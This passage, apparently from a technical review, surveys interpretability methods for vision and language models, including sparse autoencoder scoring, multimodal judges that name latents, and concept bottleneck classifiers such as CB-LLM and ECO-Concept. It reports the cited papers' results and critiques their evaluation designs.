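Part of the disagreement may come from dividing by all pairs in the monosemanticity score. Comparing all 27 combinations together also mixes differences between SAEs with differences between encoders and datasets, which can hide a consistent ordering such as the one described earlier. The disagreement therefore does not necessarily mean that interpretability has many separate aspects.

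Most of these SAEs were also not very sparse. The ordinary ones had about half of their 12,288 latents active for each patch, and the TopK ones about 2,450. Both numbers far exceed the features' 384 or 768 dimensions, so there was little pressure for each latent to have a single meaning. The third type used about 100 latents per patch and had the highest autointerpretability score in six of the nine combinations. The results are a good reason not to rely on one metric, but they are weaker evidence about SAEs with 32 active latents, like those Klotz and colleagues tested.

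The autointerpretability score also has weaknesses. It uses top and random images, the same sampling that made correlation insensitive to overly general names. LLaVA's captions lose visual detail, and many of Gemma's explanations were generic, so a low score may mean that the latent has no clear meaning, that the captions left out the relevant detail, or that Gemma's reasoning was poor. Scoring an untrained SAE in the same way would show how much of the score depends on what the SAE has learned.

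### Multimodal models as judges

A multimodal model can judge the images without captions. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 propose a name from example images and then decide whether the name applied to new ones. They compared its answers with the latent's activations on up to 100 active and 100 inactive images.

To check that the judge gives high scores to correct names, the researchers tested it on synthetic faces with known attributes, such as glasses and hats, using linear classifiers in place of SAE latents. The true attribute names had an average F1 of 88.2 per cent, and GPT-4.1's own names had 85.2 or 87.5 per cent, depending on how the researchers chose the contrasting images.

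However, using equal numbers of active and inactive images makes overly general names look better. In the first table of this section, "animal" had an F1 of 0.17 and "striped" had 0.67. On a balanced sample of 40 active and 40 inactive images, their expected F1 scores would be about 0.82 and 0.85. The score for "animal" would rise so much because the sample would leave out most of the inactive animal images that lower it in the full set.

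Meissen and colleagues also found that the most activating images can produce worse names. They gave GPT-4.1 either the most extreme examples or random ones above a moderate threshold. Using the extreme examples lowered F1 from 69.9 to 63.6 per cent for tissue slides and from 71.2 to 65.0 per cent for satellite images. One latent represented unusually pale staining, but the images that activated it most could be empty slides. On the synthetic faces, which contain few such outliers, extreme examples did almost as well as the best alternative.

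Using generated image pairs that differ only in the concept, instead of random contrasting images, raised F1 from 65.9 to 67.2 per cent on faces but lowered it from 68.4 to 60.5 on tissue slides and from 69.6 to 65.2 on satellite images. An image editor can remove a pair of glasses, but it is unclear what a satellite image of open water should look like without the water. For the same reason, tests based on edited images suit objects and local details better than properties of a whole scene.

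A model that judges a name it proposed may repeat its own mistake. For example, GPT-4.1 might mistake a scanner's pale tint for diseased tissue, name a latent "diseased tissue", and then find diseased tissue in every image with the tint. The wrong name would get a high F1. The same can happen when CLIP supplies a name and a closely related model such as SigLIP tests it. An unrelated judge would reduce this risk, but both models may have learned the same error from similar captions. A pathologist could catch the error by checking a sample of the slides, including some that don't activate the latent.

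## Concept vocabularies for language and multimodal models

Most steps for building a concept classifier also work for text inputs. A language model still proposes the concepts, similarity scores replace human labels, and a sparse final layer adds up the concept scores. The main change is that a sentence encoder replaces CLIP, because it can compare a text directly with a phrase. Concepts also no longer have to be visible, so a classifier for restaurant reviews can use a concept such as "overpriced".

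### A bottleneck for text

Sun, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability*, built a text classifier called CB-LLM, modelled on Label-free CBM. For each class, they gave ChatGPT four handwritten examples of typical features and asked for a set number of others. This produced 248 concepts for positive and negative Yelp reviews, and 476 for the 14 categories of DBpedia, a collection of short encyclopaedia entries. Concepts include "clever and unexpected humor" for films and "the artist's born date" for DBpedia.

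The score of concept cᵢ for a text x is

Sᵢ(x) = E(cᵢ) · E(x),

where E is the sentence encoder. The encoder has to process each text and each concept only once, which takes about 560,000 runs for DBpedia. Asking a language model about every pair would take 267 million queries.

A text can be similar to a concept without expressing it. "The food was not overpriced" resembles "overpriced", so an encoder may give it a high score. CB-LLM therefore uses the class labels to correct the scores. It keeps positive scores for concepts that ChatGPT listed for the text's true class and sets all others to zero. For example, a negative review that praises the lobster but complains about the prices might score 0.5 for "overpriced" and 0.4 for "amazing flavors". The correction keeps the 0.5 but changes the 0.4 to zero because "amazing flavors" belongs to the positive class, even though the reviewer liked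 the food.

A new layer then learns to match the corrected scores, using the same cos-cubed similarity as Label-free CBM. This training also changes the weights of the underlying language model, so the explanations describe the retrained model rather than the original. CB-LLM sets negative activations to zero because their meaning is unclear. A negative value for "overpriced" could mean that the food was cheap or that the review didn't mention the price.

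The table shows accuracy in per cent from the later version of the work, *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024). All but the third row use RoBERTa, a language model that turns text into vectors.

| Model | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without correction | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| CB-LLM with correction | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
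| Bottleneck with concepts labelled by Llama 3 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa without a bottleneck | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |

With the correction, CB-LLM comes within 0.6 percentage points of the unrestricted model on every dataset. The uncorrected version was behind the bottleneck labelled by Llama 3 on three of the four datasets, although Sun and colleagues write that it significantly outperforms that bottleneck. The Llama 3 bottleneck had labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset, because labelling them took 8.8 hours.

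The correction may improve accuracy without improving the concepts. It gives every concept from the positive list a target of zero on every negative review, so a neuron can match its targets fairly well by detecting sentiment alone. VLG-CBM had a similar problem when it searched for concepts only in images of their own class. Some of CB-LLM's explanations are consistent with this. For a positive restaurant review, the five most influential concepts included "great warranty and support". For a sentence praising a film's humour, colour and style, they included "stunning and exotic locations", which the sentence doesn't mention.

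Crowd workers rated how well a concept's name matched the texts that activated it most. In the larger of two studies, the average rating was 3.92 out of 5, compared with 3.08 for random texts. The study covered only the ten most strongly activated concepts per dataset. Random texts from the same class would have been a fairer control, since almost any negative review matches a concept named after a complaint better than a positive review does.

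Sun and colleagues also switched off the "overpriced" neuron, which changed 2,726 Yelp predictions from negative to positive. Another language model judged that 79 per cent of these reviews complained about prices, so the neuron's name seems reasonable. But the classifier was 98.1 per cent accurate and made only about 740 mistakes on the 38,000 test reviews, so roughly 2,000 or more of the changed predictions had been correct. Switching off the concept makes sense for judging the food regardless of price, but not for predicting whether the reviewer was satisfied.

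The later version also generates text. Named concepts can't account for every word a model writes, so Sun and colleagues put a layer of unnamed neurons beside the concept layer. During training, a classifier learns to predict the concepts from the unnamed neurons, while those neurons are trained to make it fail. This pushes information about the concepts into the named neurons. In the main experiments, the concepts were the dataset labels, such as "sport" and "business". Raising the activation of one news concept produced text on that topic 85 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent without the adversarial training. The named neurons can therefore steer the topic, but they explain little about the choice of individual words.

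### Finding text concepts during training

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, argue that an incomplete or biased list of concepts can harm both accuracy and explanations. In one beer review, for example, a drinker praises a lager for quenching thirst on a hot day, which doesn't fit well under appearance, aroma, palate or taste, the four concepts in a standard annotated dataset. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, raise a similar objection to testing existing language models for a fixed set of concepts.

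ECO-Concept, the method of Sun, Wang and colleagues, starts with a set of random vectors, one per concept. The method divides each word's attention among these vectors. A concept's score is its total attention over the text, and a final layer predicts the class from these scores. Two training terms encourage each concept to stay consistent across texts and to differ from the others.

To make the concepts understandable, a language model summarises what is common to the texts where a concept receives the most attention. Another language model uses the summary to highlight the relevant words in other texts. Training then reduces the difference between the highlights and the concept's attention. If the language model finds no meaning in a concept, training pushes the concept's attention towards zero.

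ECO-Concept matched or slightly beat an ordinary RoBERTa classifier on all seven datasets. It also beat three other discovery methods on six of the seven in a measure of whether the concepts had a recognisable meaning. The exception was Twitter posts, where a competing method scored 0.80 and ECO-Concept 0.60. These results show that a classifier can work without a fixed list of concepts. However, the language model still limits which concepts remain, because a pattern that helps classification but is hard to summarise may disappear during training. ECO-Concept is therefore less suited to finding everything a classifier would otherwise use.

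Fixed vocabularies contain more concepts than any one task or prediction needs. *AnyBottle* (2026) instead selects from a pool of unnamed concepts, such as the latents of a sparse autoencoder. An ordinary classifier trained on the same features acts as a guide. Each round examines inputs where the predictions of the bottleneck and the guide differ, and adds the concept that best explains the bottleneck's errors. The final model can stop after a few concepts on easy inputs and use more on hard ones. The same procedure works for images and text, but someone still has to name the chosen latents.

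Text can also replace the concept layer of an image classifier. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) use a multimodal model to caption each image, train a classifier on the captions alone, and then look for concepts in that classifier. They argue that fixed concept lists restrict which concepts can be discovered, and that their design prevents leakage because no visual features bypass the text. But the captions can still reveal the class, for example by naming a bird's species instead of describing the bird.

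### The concepts behind the word "dog"

A large multimodal model consists of an image encoder, a language model and a connector that passes information from one to the other. The language model writes answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the multimodal model has its own vocabulary. To choose the next token, the output layer multiplies the final vector by a matrix W_U with one row per token. Each token's score is the inner product of its row with the vector. An analyst can multiply a dictionary direction by W_U in the same way to find the tokens with the highest scores.

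Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, used this to study what a captioning model represents when it writes "dog". They took 3,693 photographs for which both the model's caption and a human caption contained the word. For each one, they recorded the vector from which the model chose "dog", just before the output layer. They then factorised the matrix Z of these vectors as

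Z ≈ UV,

where each column of U is a concept direction and V holds the strength of each concept in each photograph. They used 20 concepts. Ordinary NMF doesn't work here because the vectors contain negative numbers. Parekh and colleagues therefore used semi-NMF, which requires only the strengths in V to be non-negative, and added an L1 penalty to make them sparse.

Parekh and colleagues then describe each concept with the five photographs in which it is strongest and a list of words from W_U u, where u is the concept's direction. For the list, they take the 15 highest-scoring tokens and keep only English words of at least three letters, leaving out common ones such as "the". One concept separated hot dogs from the animals. Others corresponded to black fur, brown fur, long hair, puppies, running or playing, and dogs together with cats.

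To test the words, Parekh and colleagues used CLIP to compare new photographs of dogs with the words for each photograph's strongest concept. The average score was 0.61, compared with 0.52 for random words and 0.78 for human captions, so the words closed only about a third of the gap between the two. A much simpler method that uses the longest recorded vectors as its dictionary scored higher than semi-NMF on buses, with 0.67 against 0.63. But its bus concepts shared 62 per cent of their words on average, compared with 18 per cent for semi-NMF. Semi-NMF is therefore more useful for separating different aspects of an object than for finding words that fit it.

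This test could favour models that use CLIP as their image encoder. Parekh and colleagues repeated it with two encoders trained without captions and got almost the same scores for dogs, 0.61 and 0.60.

They also labelled about 160 test photographs by hand and checked which ones activated each of four concepts to more than half its maximum. All the photographs that passed this threshold for the hot-dog concept showed hot dogs. The share of correct matches was 93 per cent for black dogs, 76 per cent for brown or orange dogs, and 50 per cent for bulldogs. The bulldog concept also responded to toy dogs, which were already visible among its top images. The brown-dog concept sometimes responded to dark dogs, though nothing in its images or words had suggested this.

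In early layers, the words matched the images no better than random words did. The match improved noticeably between layers 20 and 25 of 32, and Parekh and colleagues conclude that the structure connecting images and words begins to appear there. However, the output layer was trained only on the last layer's vectors. An earlier layer might represent "black dog" along a direction that the output layer doesn't map to those words. Training a separate output layer for each depth would help distinguish concepts that are missing from those that the original output layer can't decode.

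### Scoring images and text on the same concepts

CLIP compares an image with a text but doesn't show which properties they share. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a concept layer to each of CLIP's encoders. Both layers produce scores for the same list of concepts. The image layer learns from an object detector's labels, and the text layer learns from a sentence encoder, as in CB-LLM. After setting negative scores to zero, the model calculates the match between an image and a text as

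z = Σ I_c T_c / (‖I‖ ‖T‖), summed over the n largest products I_c T_c,

where I_c and T_c are the image and text scores for concept c. A constant multiplies the result. The products show how much each concept contributes.

This made-up example shows how the method handles the two meanings of "crane". Each column has length one.

| Concept | Photo of a bird | Photo of a machine | Query "crane" | Query "crane, the animal" |
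|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| machine | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| water | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the query "crane", the machine scores 0.80 and the bird 0.48. Changing the query to "crane, the animal" raises the bird's score to 0.77 and lowers the machine's to 0.28. Water contributes nothing because neither query involves it. The model doesn't need a new final layer for a new query, so it can search for images or recognise classes that it did not train on.

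With about five concepts per prediction, the model averaged 71.1 per cent accuracy on four datasets, compared with 68.6 for VLG-CBM. Almost all of the lead came from ImageNet, and VLG-CBM was slightly better on birds. Shi and colleagues also trained a version on captioned web images, using SpLiCE's 15,000-word vocabulary, and tested it on other datasets without further training. Even with no limit on the number of concepts, this version identified only 36.3 per cent of the birds, compared with 62.3 per cent for CLIP. Shi and colleagues suspect that the general vocabulary lacks words for the attributes that distinguish bird species.

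The explanations are also less reliable for abstract queries. The query "hit the sack" retrieved a picture of a child in bed, with "toddler bed", "infant" and "blankets" as the main concepts. In other cases, the text layer identified suitable concepts but the image layer missed them. Shi and colleagues attribute this partly to the object detector, which labels concrete things better than moods or idioms. Even for the query "crane, the animal", the concept "lobster" made the third-largest contribution to the match with a photograph of the bird.

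To check whether the named scores affect the decision, Shi and colleagues raised the image scores of concepts labelled as present. Accuracy rose from 81.7 to 87.1 per cent on ImageNet and from 76.5 to 83.2 per cent on birds. When they shuffled the labels among the concepts, accuracy was only 81.1 and 53.5 per cent, so the gain depends on which scores they raise. But in the training images, the detector searched only for concepts written for the true class. If the test labels came from the same procedure, they revealed the class, and a person correcting concepts by looking at the picture would probably improve accuracy less.

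In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) use news items that have a photograph and a short abstract. They add each concept's image and text scores to get one target. Their initial model reached 98.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.5 per cent for CLIP without a bottleneck. The combined score is easy to read, but it doesn't show whether "stadium" comes from the photograph or the abstract. Their full method also penalises leakage during training, using a version of Parisini and colleagues' CTL measure. Because the "true" concept scores come from CLIP and a sentence encoder, the penalty can't detect class information that these scores already contain.

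### Supplied words and the model's own words

An external vocabulary can contain whole phrases, such as "human rights violations and advocacy", and an analyst can use it to look for the same concept in several models. Its errors often come from the model that supplies the scores or labels. A sentence encoder may fail to distinguish a topic from a claim about it, and a detector may miss anything that isn't an object.

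Labelling concepts with words from the output layer requires neither a word list nor a second encoder. Because Z ≈ UV, multiplying both sides by W_U splits the token scores into one contribution per concept, apart from a normalisation step. The words for a concept are therefore the tokens it makes more likely. They reflect the model's own computation more closely than CLIP similarities do, but they describe the concept's effect on the next word rather than what the picture shows. For example, a concept for dogs on leashes might raise the score of "walk" even if the dog is sitting still.

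Single tokens are also less precise than phrases. Given "long", "hair" and "brown", a reader has to guess whether "brown" describes the hair or the dog. Some properties may affect the model but have no suitable word. If a direction represents blurred photographs but the model never outputs words for blur, the direction will still have highest-scoring tokens, and a reader may find a meaning in them that isn't there.

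Another language model can describe the texts that activate a neuron, which allows longer names such as "references to the 1980s". But Feldhus and Kopf warn that these descriptions are often too general and can change with the wording of the prompt. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Only about 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for how well they predicted the neurons' activations.

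An intervention can test a concept name from any of these sources. For example, an analyst could remove the hot-dog concept's direction from the vector and let the model continue the caption. If the direction represents hot dogs, descriptions of the bun and mustard should become less likely, while captions of real dogs should stay the same.
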